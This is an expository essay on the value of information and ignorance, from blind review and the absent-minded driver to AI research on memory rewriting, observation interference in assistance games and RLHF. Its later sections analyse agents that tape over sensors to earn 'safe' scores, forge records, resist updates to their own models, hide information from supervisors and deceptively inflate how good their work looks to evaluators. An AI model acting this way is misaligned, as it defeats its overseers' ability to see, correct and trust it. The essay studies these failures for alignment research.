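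Blind review of scientific papers also serves fairness. Suppose papers from a famous department are sound 70% of the time and other papers 50% of the time, and a careful reader judges soundness correctly 80% of the time. After a favourable reading, a paper is 90% likely to be sound if it comes from the famous department and 80% likely if it does not. An editor who requires an 85% chance of soundness would accept the first paper and reject the second, although the reader judged them equally good. If half of all papers come from each source and the editor cannot see where a paper comes from, both papers are 86% likely to be sound, and she accepts both.

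This editor has no bias to correct, and by her own standard she makes better decisions when she sees the names. If she hides them anyway, she gives up some accuracy so that authors are judged by their work alone. A reviewer who would overreact to a famous name has a different reason to hide it, since doing so may make her judgements more accurate.

People can also use ignorance as an excuse for unfairness. In an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang, a player could take $6 or $5. Depending on chance, taking the $6 would leave a partner with either $1 or $5, and taking the $5 would leave the partner with the other amount. The player could find out which in private and for free. Golman and colleagues report that only 56% did so, and that players made more selfish choices than when they saw the partner's payoffs automatically. These players avoided the fact that mattered most to the person they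 could harm, unlike a reviewer who hides names to protect her judgement from a distraction.

### When the experience itself matters

A patient who has an anaesthetic before surgery has good reason to give up a source of information about her body, because pain is bad in itself and the surgeon can see the wound. Films also replace what people would otherwise see and hear. Hibbard explains that this is harmless in his own case because a film changes his model of a make-believe world but not his model of the real one.

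Not knowing something can also make an experience more enjoyable, which is why someone who has recorded a football match avoids hearing the score. With bad news, the benefit may be not having to think about it. Golman and colleagues describe a study by Ganguly and Tasoff that offered people tests for two types of herpes. To avoid learning the result, 5% gave up $10 for the milder type and 16% did so for the type they considered more serious.

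Brunnermeier and Parker took this further in 2005 with a model, which Golman and colleagues summarise, of people who choose optimistic beliefs because looking forward to good things makes them happier now. A simplified version shows why some optimism could be worth having. Suppose a plan will succeed with probability p, and a person believes that the probability is b. Her hope adds h · b to her utility, and the poor decisions that result from a false belief subtract c · (b − p)². The best belief for her is then

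b = p + h / (2c)

The best belief for her is always higher than the true probability, p. If p is 0.5, h is 2 and c is 10, she does best to believe 0.6, which gains her 0.2 from hope and loses her 0.1 through worse decisions. If she believed 0.8, she would gain 0.6 and lose 0.9. A small error barely affects her decisions, but as the error grows, the losses grow faster than the pleasure.

The philosopher Robert Nozick considered the extreme case in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, unaware that the events were unreal. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, and the machine would give them only the feeling of both.

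Suppose real life offers someone an experience worth 5 and real achievements worth 5, and Nozick's experience machine offers an experience worth 10 and no achievements. If she gives achievements k times the weight of experience, real life is worth 5 + 5k and the machine is worth 10, so she should refuse the machine if k is above 1. Some people may refuse only because they dislike such a drastic change. When Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they had been in the machine all along, many said they would stay. Nozick's example therefore doesn't prove that everyone cares about reality, but someone who does has a sound reason to stay out.

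### Tracing where the gain comes from

These cases suggest a test for changes to one's own perception. It is an original synthesis, not a result from the literature. To apply it, trace how the expected gain would reach the agent:

| How the gain arrives | Example | What would remove the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Through the world | A sealant repairs the valve but coats the lens | The repair fails |
| Through felt experience | A patient has an anaesthetic | The operation would have been painless anyway |
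| Through the agent's later choices | Ulysses blocks his ears | He would have steered safely anyway |
| Through other people's reactions | A bargainer refuses to see the first demand | The other side does not know that she refused |
| Only through a reading mistaken for what it measures | An agent tapes a picture over the lens to make the valve "safe" | The agent judges the valve instead of the report |

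Only a change of the last kind is self-defeating, because it improves a measurement without improving what the measurement was supposed to track. The other kinds can still be bad choices. For example, plugging Ulysses's ears with wax passes the test but is worth less than tying him to the mast.

A single action can bring several kinds of gain. Suppose a woman who wants to lose weight sets her bathroom scale to read three kilograms too low. If the lower number cheers her up, she gains through experience, and if it encourages her to keep exercising, she gains through her later choices. If she counts the three kilograms as progress, she is mistaking the reading for her weight. The gains in mood and exercise may disappear if she remembers changing the scale.

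An agent can separate the kinds of gain by imagining that the reading changes while everything else stays the same, including its own feelings and what anyone does as a result. If the reading was only supposed to measure something else, any value that remains is spurious, and the agent should subtract it. Suppose the valve agent counts 30 points for each "safe" report because it treats the report as the valve's condition. Taping the lens raises the chance of such a report from 0.74 to 1, which seems to be worth 7.8 points. The agent also loses the camera's help in deciding whether to open the valve, which was worth 6.2, so it calculates a net gain of 1.6. Once it subtracts the spurious 7.8, the tape is worth −6.2.

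### Painkillers and hopeful beliefs

A painkiller brings a real gain, but it can also hide an injury. Suppose a runner with a sore ankle has a sprain with probability 0.8 and a fracture with probability 0.2. With a sprain, running the race is worth 10 if she takes a painkiller and 6 if she feels the pain. With a fracture, the pain stops her at the start and she gets 0, unless she takes a painkiller and runs, in which case she gets −60.

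| What the runner does | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Runs without a painkiller | 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 |
| Takes a painkiller and runs | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4 |
| Gets an X-ray, which lowers her utility by 1, and takes a painkiller and runs only if there is no fracture | 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 |

The painkiller on its own is a bad choice here because she loses more through her later decisions than she gains in comfort. It would be better than running in pain only if the chance of a fracture were below about 6%. But once an X-ray has replaced the information from the pain, she can safely take the painkiller. Her choice becomes self-defeating if she takes the relief as a sign that her ankle has healed.

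Motivated optimism also brings both real gains and real losses. In an experiment with adults in Copenhagen, *Strategic ignorance of health risk* found that 46% chose not to learn how many calories a meal contained before they ate it. On average, they ate more calories than they would have if they had known, and they played down the risk that their preferred meal was high in calories. They gained real pleasure from the meal and any overeating did real harm, but their more hopeful belief did not make the meal healthier.

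These diners chose to stay ignorant, as does the nonsmoker who avoids reading about nicotine. She does it to protect a long-term plan from a later temptation, whereas they did it to give in to a present one. Whether the diners chose well depends on how much they value their future health, and on whether they would endorse that valuation when no meal was in front of them.

Golman and colleagues describe a study by Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey of people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. Those who had not been tested made major life decisions much like people who knew they did not carry the disease. They may value the years of hope highly, but those who do carry it may also make decisions, such as whether to have children, that they would have made differently had they known.

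People may also overestimate how much ignorance will comfort them. In a study by Smith and colleagues, patients whose bowel operations were permanent became steadily happier over six months, while those whose operations might be reversible became less happy unless doctors reversed them. Those patients had not chosen their uncertainty, but the result suggests hope can keep people from adapting to bad news. Anyone who avoids a test to feel better should therefore consider how she will feel months later as well as today.

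### An agent that values only experience

For someone who cares only about how her life feels, a reliable experience machine is a good choice. She wants pleasure itself, not something else that it measures, so she makes no mistake by pursuing it directly. This holds even if pleasure and pain evolved as signals of what helps or harms the body and the machine corrupts them, because people do not have to share the aims of evolution, any more than an agent has to share its designer's.

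Even this person can defeat her own aim. If she tracks her mood with an app and edits the records to show that she is happy, she won't feel any better. She also has reason to monitor the world for as long as it can affect her. For example, if nobody else maintains the machine, she needs to know when it is about to fail.

An artificial agent whose utility function scores the camera's report itself is in a similar position, whether or not it feels anything. Taping the lens is consistent with the agent's own goal, although it may defeat its designers' purpose.

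## Valuing actions that rewrite memory or beliefs

An agent that tapes a picture over its camera can remember the tape and ignore the picture. Changes to memory lack this safeguard, because an agent that deletes a memory may also forget that the memory existed.

An agent can treat its memory as a channel to its later self. A camera's observation function gives the chance of each report in each state of the world, and the corresponding function for memory gives the chance of each later memory after each possible history. Writing a note makes this channel more accurate. Erasing the note makes different histories look the same later, just as the tape makes every valve look safe.

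### What one remembered bit is worth

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes an absent-minded driver who sits in a bar planning his way home. To get home, which is worth 4, he has to leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he takes neither, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

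He cannot plan to leave at the second exit, because he would not recognise it. If he always leaves he gets 0, and if he never leaves he gets 1. He does better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected utility is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This reaches its maximum of 4/3 when p is 2/3. If he could remember one bit recording whether he has passed an exit, he would get home every time and receive 4. The bit is therefore worth 4 − 4/3 = 8/3.

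A less reliable memory is still valuable. Suppose he has a counter that reads "first" or "second" and is right nine times in ten at each exit. If he leaves only when it reads "second", he gets past the first exit with probability 0.9 and then expects 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7. His expected total is 0.9 × 3.7 = 3.33, so the counter is worth about 2.

In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) measure the same gain as a ratio, the utility with perfect recall divided by the utility without it. The ratio is 3 for the driver, and it is never below 1 for a single player who plays optimally, since such a player can ignore a memory. They show that forgetting can hurt this player in only two ways. He may face the same situation more than once without knowing it, like the driver, or he may forget the result of a chance event. In one of their games, a player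 must go left for half the rounds and right for the other half, but loses his memory after every round. His best policy is to toss a coin each time. Over ten rounds he succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, whereas with memory he would always succeed.

### How the driver should reason at an exit

The figure of 8/3 assumes that the driver will keep to his plan. When he reaches an exit, he may think again. His plan always takes him to the first exit and takes him to the second two times in three, so he is 60% confident that he is at the first. If he now picks a new p for this exit and any later one, he expects

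0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

This is highest when p is 1/3, so he wants to abandon his plan. Yet his preferences haven't changed since he was in the bar, where he already knew he would reach an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny any inconsistency. They hold that a driver at one exit controls only what he does there and should treat his behaviour at the other as fixed. If he would continue at the other exit with probability 2/3, leaving now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

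Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, survey the replies and find that most support the original plan of leaving with probability 1/3. The exception is an approach Barton Lipman describes, in which the driver assumes that his current decision will also govern his later choices. The only plan consistent with this reasoning is to leave with probability 5/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 when evaluated at the bar.

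In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Itzhak Gilboa recommends describing the problem so that nobody unknowingly faces the same decision twice. His version has two agents, each equally likely to reach the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein object that these agents could agree that one always leaves and the other always continues, for an expected payoff of 2. The driver cannot do this because he cannot tell which agent he is.

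This dispute affects the value of memory only by changing what we predict the driver will do without it. In the bar, the bit is worth 2.67 if he will keep to his plan and 2.81 if he will settle on Lipman's.

### When to trust a later self

A memory helps the driver only if it leads him to beliefs that he would accept now. Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, from 1984, requires people to trust their later beliefs in this way. If Cr₀(A) is someone's present confidence in a claim A and Cr₁(A) is her later confidence, the principle is

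Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

So if she learns only that she will later be 90% confident of A, she should be 90% confident now. Ordinary learning fits the principle. The camera may raise or lower the valve agent's confidence, but its expected later confidence is still 0.8.

The principle can fail in cases involving drugs or memory loss. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects the main counterexamples. In one, from David Christensen, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. The principle implies that someone who knows she will take LSQ should already be 99% confident that she will be able to fly.

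Van Fraassen defended the principle with a betting argument. Suppose the woman is 1% confident that she can fly if she takes the drug, and thinks there is an even chance that she will take it. A bookmaker pays her 1 cent for a ticket that pays $1 if she can fly, with the sale cancelled if she doesn't take the drug. Once the drug has worked, he sells the ticket back to her for 99 cents. He makes 98 cents if she takes the drug and nothing otherwise. He can turn this into a certain profit of 49 cents by adding a side bet on whether she takes it, at odds she considers fair.

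It would be unreasonable for the woman to believe now that she can fly just to avoid losing 49 cents. Briggs concludes that her present beliefs need not be incoherent, because the bets show only that she doubts her later self, which is reasonable.

In Frank Arntzenius's counterexample, a traveller can lose confidence in a true belief without being drugged or having his memory altered. Monks toss a fair coin to choose his route to the city of Shangri-La. If it lands heads, he goes through the mountains and remembers them. If it lands tails, he goes by sea, and the monks replace his memories of the sea with memories of the mountains. On the mountain path he is certain where he is. When he arrives, his confidence that he came through the mountains will drop to one half, because he would remember them in either case. His memories are accurate, but the channel that delivers them is now useless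 for learning which route he took.

Briggs repairs the principle by requiring reflection only of someone who is certain that she will update by Bayes' rule on true evidence. Someone who is nearly certain of this should still come close to obeying the original principle. She should therefore not ignore her later beliefs because of a small chance of corruption, which calls for only a small correction.

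### Scoring a rewrite with present beliefs

An agent that is thinking of changing its memory has to predict what its later self will believe and do, but it should score the results with the probabilities and utility function it has now. If h is its history so far, the value of an action a is

V(a) = −cost(a) + Σ_s P(s|h) Σ_m P(m|s,h,a) · u(s,d(m))

m is everything the later agent will base its decision on, including new sensor readings, and d(m) is that decision. In the formula for sensors, the agent chose the best decision after each report. Here d(m) is a prediction, because the later agent will choose what looks best according to beliefs that may be wrong.

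Suppose a perfectly reliable inspection has shown that the valve is faulty. The agent can keep the record, erase it, or replace it with a forged record that says the valve is safe. Its later self will also have the ordinary camera.

| What the agent does with the record | What its later self does | Value by later beliefs | Value by present beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | Leaves the valve shut | 0 | 0 |
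| Erases it | Opens the valve if the camera reports "safe" | 6.2 | −5 |
| Forges a good one | Opens the valve whatever the camera reports | 10 | −50 |

An agent that valued actions by its later beliefs would rank forgery highest, although forgery guarantees the worst outcome. The row for erasure assumes that the later agent does not know why the record is missing. If it knows that it erases only bad records, it can infer from an empty file that the valve is faulty.

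An agent that uses its present probabilities can still account for what its later self learns. If a new reading e might arrive, the agent scores the resulting decision using P(s|h,e), the probability it now assigns to s given h and that reading.

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring define an optimal agent whose code and memory lie inside the environment, which can rewrite both at every step. They value a program by predicting which programs will replace it and what those will do, but they score every future with one fixed utility function and one set of prior probabilities.

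### Changes to the model that forms beliefs

An agent can also change its later beliefs by altering the predictive model it uses to interpret its records, while leaving the records unchanged. Everitt and colleagues study this in agents with belief-based rewards, where the reward function may incorrectly decode beliefs because of how a new model stores them.

Suppose engineers offer the valve agent a new model that always recognises a faulty valve but stores the probabilities of "safe" and "faulty" in reverse order. If nobody adapts the reward function, the later agent will open faulty valves and leave safe ones shut. The present agent values this at 0.2 × (−50) = −10, compared with 6.2 under the old model. If the engineers adapt the reward function too, the new model is worth 8.

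A planner that foresees changes to itself would refuse the first offer and accept the second. Everitt and colleagues conclude that such a planner may have a reason to preserve its predictive model, or to ensure that any new model comes with a matching reward function. A planner that ignores such changes acts as if its present model will guide all its later choices. If its designers also prevent it from treating later models as evidence about the world, it has no reason to influence those models, so it would not resist either the useful update or the harmful one.

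Both results assume a fixed reward function and a private model. An agent can also foresee changes to its reward function while ignoring changes to its model, or the reverse.

A planner that resists changes to its model may also preserve the model's mistakes. If the valve agent's model leaves out the possibility of tape on the lens, the agent will assign no benefit to a new model that makes it check the lens, because it will count each check as wasted effort. It can accept the new model only if it treats its current model as fallible and expects the new one to respond better to true evidence.

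Without that expectation, a prediction that one's beliefs will change is no reason to change them. Briggs imagines an agnostic who is considering a university where all the professors think that people may choose their beliefs. The agnostic is 90% confident that studying there would make her believe in God. Her prediction reflects the university's influence and gives her no evidence that God exists.

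### Choosing which memories to retrieve

An agent that has kept all its records still has to find the right one in time. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* gives the example of a robot replacing a control board in an unfamiliar appliance. The connectors are identical, so the robot has to look at how they are arranged before it unplugs them. Hundreds of steps later, it needs its image of that arrangement, one among thousands, to put the cables back. Searching every image at every step would use too much time and energy.

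The paper proposes recalling the set of memories with the highest value of

(gain in the value of the decision) − C × (number of memories recalled)

where C is the utility lost by recalling one memory. Suppose the valve agent has stored reports from two ordinary cameras with independent errors. On average, the first report it recalls is worth 6.2 and the second adds only 0.18. If C is 0.5, it should recall one. The calculation has to consider whole sets, because two halves of a password are worthless separately and valuable together.

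The method estimates the gain by hiding parts of recorded episodes. It first learns how good each action is given the full history. It then finds which action the agent would choose with some memories hidden, and scores that action using the fuller record. This is the rule for rewriting memory applied in another setting, since the agent chooses the action with less information than the method uses to score it.

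The same estimate can credit the earlier action that obtained a useful observation, so the robot learns to look behind the panel. If several observations contain the same information, the earliest gets the credit. With exact values, this credit never overstates the action's value, but errors in the estimates could make it do so.

The experiments so far test only a retrieval system trained on ordinary rewards, without the estimates of information value. The system moves a pointer through memories arranged by where and when the agent recorded them. In a maze where the agent sees a cue and has to act on it later, this system reached an average score of 0.95 after 0.59 million training steps (six runs). A system that looked up memories by absolute position needed 0.94 million steps (six runs), and one with no retrieval needed 1.38 million (three runs). These results suggest that the pointer helps,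 but the experiments don't test whether an agent can learn the value of its memories well enough to choose among them.

The agents without retrieval solved the maze by storing the cue in their own behaviour. Some waited for a number of steps that depended on the cue. Others used the cue to decide whether to keep turning right and back, and later recovered it from what they had just seen. Piccione and Rubinstein don't allow their driver to do this. A real driver could move his watch to his other wrist after the first exit, to mark that he had passed it, and gain the full 8/3.

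### When deletion is worthwhile

Deleting a record makes sense when keeping it would lower utility by more than the record adds to later decisions. Suppose each stored record slows the valve agent's searches, lowering its utility by 0.005 per decision. Over 100 decisions, keeping the second camera's report lowers utility by 0.5, which is more than the 0.18 the report could add to the one decision it concerns. The agent should delete the report unless it has other uses. A log of the agent's own moves is often an even better candidate for deletion, because an agent with a fixed plan and a working clock can reconstruct it.

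A record can also mislead a later self that gives it too much weight. If a worn-out camera is right only half the time but the later self will trust it as much as a good one, its stored report is worth −1. A warning label would prevent the loss and keep the report available for other purposes. By Good's theorem, a record that takes no resources to keep cannot lower the expected utility of an agent that will interpret it correctly. Deletion is therefore better than a label only if storage uses resources or the later self may miss or misread the label.

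A record may be worth keeping even if the agent doubts it. Suppose a stored report reads "safe", but a glitch may have written it without any input from the camera. If the agent thinks this happened with probability c, its confidence that the valve is safe is 0.973(1 − c) + 0.8c. Opening the valve is worthwhile when that confidence is above 5/6, which is true until c reaches about 81%. If its later self will trust the report completely, the agent should therefore delete the report only when c is above that level.

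An agent cannot always detect that its memory has been corrupted. Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, study agents whose environment can rewrite their memories. Such an agent can expose some forgeries by checking whether it would have taken the recorded actions. But the environment could let the record grow, then cut off the latest part and change the last remaining observation, so that every recorded action still looks right. A reliable clock would reveal that the record is too short. Orseau and Ring argue that even a clock does not protect a reward-seeking agent whose behaviour has become predictable, because a forger can work out which actions to write down. A knowledge-seeking agent is harder to fool because its actions are harder to predict.

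They also prove that an agent may need to act at random when it cannot trust its memory. In their example, the environment keeps resetting the agent's memory to the same state and gives a reward only if the agent takes a different action from an earlier one. An agent that always responds to the same memory in the same way never gets the reward. If there are two actions, an agent that chooses between them by tossing a coin gets it half the time.

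Forgetting can also be valuable because of how other people respond. Berker and colleagues describe an investment bot that offers a customer a free trial. Suppose the bot's utility is 0 if it cheats during the trial, 6 if it cheats afterwards and 4 if it stays honest. If it cannot remember whether the trial is over, it does best by always being honest, and the customer can trust it. If it can remember, it will cheat after the trial. The customer foresees this and walks away, so remembering reduces the bot's utility from 4 to 0.

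In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) apply the same idea to selling information. A buyer wants to inspect a design before paying, but once he has seen it he no longer needs to pay. Suppose the design is equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing to him, and the seller wants 6. The design is worth only 5 on average, so he will not buy it unseen, and the seller will not show it to him. If he can prove that he will forget the design unless he pays, the seller can safely let him inspect it, and he will buy it only if it is worth 10. His expected gain is 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2.

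People cannot prove that they have forgotten something, but Schlegel and Sun suggest that software agents could. An agent could run inside a trusted execution environment, hardware that seals off a program's data and lets outsiders verify which program is running. The seller would still have to trust the hardware, and attackers have extracted secrets from such systems by observing their timing and memory use.

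## Changing what a human evaluator can see

An agent that tapes a picture over its own camera can no longer use the camera to decide what to do about the valve. This makes the tape a bad choice for an agent that cares about the valve itself, but the agent avoids this loss if it and its evaluator observe the valve through different channels. Suppose a supervisor sees the valve only through the camera and gives the agent a point for each "safe" reading, while the agent has its own pressure gauge. Taping the lens still raises the agent's score, and the agent stays as well informed as before. But if the supervisor uses the camera to decide whether to open the valve and does not know about the tape, her expected utility falls from 6.2 to −2.

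An agent with exactly the supervisor's goals would have no use for those points. But *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves that such an agent must sometimes take things out of her view to serve her best.

### Two players with one goal

Their model extends the POMDP to two players, a human and an assistant, whose actions jointly affect the next state. Both get the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ), where θ stands for preferences that only the human knows. The observation function, O(oᴴ, oᴬ | s′, aᴴ, aᴬ), gives the probability that the human observes oᴴ and the assistant observes oᴬ when their actions lead to state s′. Because this probability depends on both actions, each player can affect what the other sees. A pair of policies is optimal if no other pair has a higher expected total reward.

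An assistant's action â is observation-interfering if some other action a has the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but gives the human a strictly more informative observation, in the sense of Blackwell's ordering. This means that, whatever the human does, what she sees after â is a garbling of what she would have seen after a, but not the other way round. Using the sealant that repairs a valve and coats the lens does not count as interference, because the two actions must have equal effects. An omission can count, such as leaving the lens dirty if the assistant could clean it without losing reward or doing harm.

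In the first example, an assistant is installing CUDA, software for running programs on graphics cards, on a remote machine where logging is off. It can leave logging off or turn it on before installing, and the installation works half the time either way. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if not. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, so she doesn't run it and both players get 0. With a log, she runs it only if the installation succeeded, and the shared expected payoff is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though half the time the log will show that the installation failed.

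Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to interfere with the human's observations if it has no private information, meaning that her observations determine everything the assistant observes. Given an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant interferes, we can replace each interfering action with its more informative counterpart. The human can add the missing noise herself and then act as before, so the new pair earns as much as the old one. She knows when to add the noise because she knows what the assistant has seen.

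### Hiding the versions that will not work

Private information changes this result. In another example, the human asks the assistant to list which of ten CUDA versions are available. Only some of the ten work with her other software. She sees which versions are available and the assistant sees which are compatible, but it cannot send her a message. It can only hide versions from the list, so it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible actions, one of which hides nothing. She then tries to install a version, which is worth 1 if it is both available and compatible and 0 otherwise.

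If the assistant hides nothing, the human must guess among the available versions. When all arrangements with at least one working version are equally likely, she guesses right about 53% of the time. If the assistant hides every incompatible version, every version left on the list works, and she always gets a reward of 1. No policy that leaves the list alone can match this, so every optimal pair of policies includes interfering actions. The human does not need to learn a code or realise that the list is incomplete.

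Someone who knows the rule "hide whatever is incompatible" learns from the short list which versions work, which she could not learn from the full list. The short list omits which incompatible versions are available, so neither list is a garbling of the other, as with the cautious and lenient cameras. Hiding entries can therefore help her without contradicting Good's theorem, which would rule this out if the short list were a garbling of the full one.

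Emmons and colleagues therefore add a second definition, which accounts for what the human can infer from the assistant's whole policy. A policy interferes at the policy level if, at some step, the assistant could have followed a different rule that had the same effects on states and rewards but would have given the human strictly more information about the state. Hiding incompatible versions is interference at the action level but not at the policy level.

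The difference between the two levels is even clearer in a thermometer example. By default, the human sees a random number between −20 and 0 if it is cold and between 0 and 40 if it is warm. The assistant has hints about the temperature and can overwrite the number. Writing "12" whatever the temperature would give her no information, so each act of overwriting, taken on its own, is interference. But a policy of writing the best estimate can give her more information than the original number did. Conversely, an assistant can interfere at the policy level by doing nothing. For example, if it knows that a door is locked, it can withhold this by not trying the handle in front of the human, even though trying it would reveal the lock and change nothing else.

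### Why some optimal pair never interferes at the policy level

The main theorem says that every game of this kind has an optimal pair in which the assistant does not interfere at the policy level. The proof builds the assistant's policy one time step at a time:

1. Hold the earlier choices fixed, and collect every rule the assistant could follow at this step as part of an optimal pair.
2. From these, choose the rule that leaves the human with the lowest expected entropy about the state. A lowest value exists because expected utility varies continuously with the policies.
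3. Suppose another rule had the same effects on states and rewards but was strictly more informative. The human could garble its observations herself and act as before, so this rule would also belong to an optimal pair.
4. A strictly more informative rule would leave her with lower expected entropy, which contradicts the choice in step 2. So there is no such rule.

Step 3 extends the idea behind Good's theorem, that an agent can always ignore what it sees. With two players, the human's policy has to change along with the assistant's, and the step works because both want the same result. Emmons and colleagues credit Bassan and co-authors (2003) with showing earlier that extra information helps in a class of games that includes common-payoff games. That result covers a single simultaneous move, whereas the human and the assistant also affect each other's observations over time.

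Better information cannot lower the best shared payoff, but it can change who should decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that can act, wait for approval or switch itself off. In one game, the assistant knows whether some code is old or new, and the human knows which operating system she has. The expected payoff is 1 if the assistant always waits for approval, but 1.75 if it runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new. The paper also shows that giving the human more information can make the optimal assistant defer to her less often.

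### Humans who choose simply or make mistakes

The main theorem allows the human to follow any policy that suits the pair, however odd. In a third example, she chooses between two computers for a job, and the assistant will later choose one for her. She strongly prefers either machines built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, and weakly prefers one of two brands of ordinary processor. The assistant knows neither preference. Today both computers are ordinary, so her choice would reveal only which brand she prefers, but the assistant can make one look like a graphics machine.

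Getting her favourite brand today is worth 1, and getting the right type of machine later is worth 10. If all her possible preferences are equally likely, an honest display has an expected value of 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. With the false display, she picks a brand at random but reveals the type she wants, which raises the expected value to 0.5 + 10 = 10.5. She and the assistant could also get 10.5 without interference if she used her choice as a code, picking the first computer to mean "graphics" and the second to mean "ordinary". Emmons and colleagues consider that implausible without a prior agreement. If she instead picks what looks best, the assistant's best response is to interfere at both levels.

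Human error provides another reason. Someone has to choose between two options for a command. One is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal chances. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says only which option is better. Neither player has private information. According to the Boltzmann model of human error, she chooses action a with probability

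P(a) = exp(β · EU(a)) / Σ exp(β · EU(a′)), summed over all actions a′

She makes fewer mistakes at higher β and chooses at random at β = 0. After reading the summary, she expects 4 from the better option. At β = 1, she picks it 98.2% of the time, for an average of 3.93. After reading the manual, she picks it 99.9% of the time if it is worth 7 but only 73.1% of the time if it is worth 1, for an average of 3.86.

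| β | Full manual | Short summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 2 | 3.94 | 4.00 |

The summary is better than the manual only when β is above about 0.774, so it does not help the most error-prone readers. The manual makes the reader more careful when a lot is at stake and more careless when little is, and at high β the added carelessness outweighs the added care. The formula does not include the manual's length, and the reader errs because she learns that the choice hardly matters, not because she is tired or confused. The example is therefore a weaker case for short documents than it first appears.

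### Choosing among five products

Emmons and colleagues simulated a game with five products to measure the trade-off between conveying information and destroying it. Each product has two ratings, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The human sees only the first rating of each product, and the assistant sees the second rating of some of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, and the human chooses from the rest by the Boltzmann rule. The assistant's best policy is to hide the products with the lowest second ratings, counting any rating it cannot see as 0.5.

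The experiments used 30,000 trials to estimate the payoff in each setting. In the first experiment, the assistant saw two ratings, and β, which measures the human's rationality, took nine values from 0.01 to 100. At 0.01, when the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which made the choice for her. As she became more rational, hiding too many products kept her from using what she knew.

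The second experiment made the human perfectly rational and varied the number of ratings the assistant could see. The rules of the game give these exact expected payoffs:

| Products hidden | Assistant sees no ratings | Sees two | Sees all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

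An assistant with no private ratings should hide nothing, as the theorem implies. With two private ratings it should hide one product, and with all five it should hide two or three. The gains from hiding products are modest, at most 0.08 on a payoff of 1.33. If the assistant could tell the human all five ratings, she could choose the product with the highest total and do even better.

### What the human has to know

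A human who knows the assistant's policy, or has calibrated probabilities over the policies it might have, can form calibrated beliefs even if it interferes with her observations. Claims she holds with 70% confidence, for example, are then true 70% of the time. Emmons and colleagues therefore call this interference rather than deception. A supervisor who knows that her assistant covers the lens whenever the valve is faulty can read a black screen as a warning. Without that knowledge, she may blame a broken camera and rely on an older reading.

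If the assistant can send unlimited free messages, some optimal pair of policies contains no interfering actions. If messages can go both ways, the assistant need not interfere at either level, even with a human who takes everything at face value and picks what looks best. But reading takes time, and people misunderstand messages, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter even for assistants that can send text. Even so, a brief note that four incompatible versions are missing from the list would protect a human who wanted the full list for some other purpose.

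The players also have to find a good pair of policies, which is computationally intractable in general. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for learning near-optimal pairs through repeated play, in a simpler setting where the assistant sees only the human's action and responds to it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models an assistant that can ask before acting and a human whose corrections depend on what she believes the assistant has privately observed.

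### Feedback from someone with a partial view

All of these results require the assistant to have the human's goals. Designers often try to instil those goals through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a system's attempts at a task and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) had already analysed what this training rewards when people see only part of each attempt.

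In their model, the evaluator sees observations of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the attempt by its expected value under that belief. Standard training then maximises J_obs, how good a policy looks to her on average, instead of J, how good it is. The two are related by

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

where E⁺ is the average amount by which she overestimates an attempt and E⁻ the average amount by which she underestimates one. Suppose the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best. The first policy has a lower J and a higher J_obs, so it must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻ or both. Raising E⁺ to look better is "deceptive inflation". Lowering E⁻ at the expense of real value is "overjustification", as when a student spends a whole meeting proving how hard she worked and leaves no time to plan the next step. Lang and colleagues prove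 that at least one of these must occur if the state fully determines what the evaluator sees.

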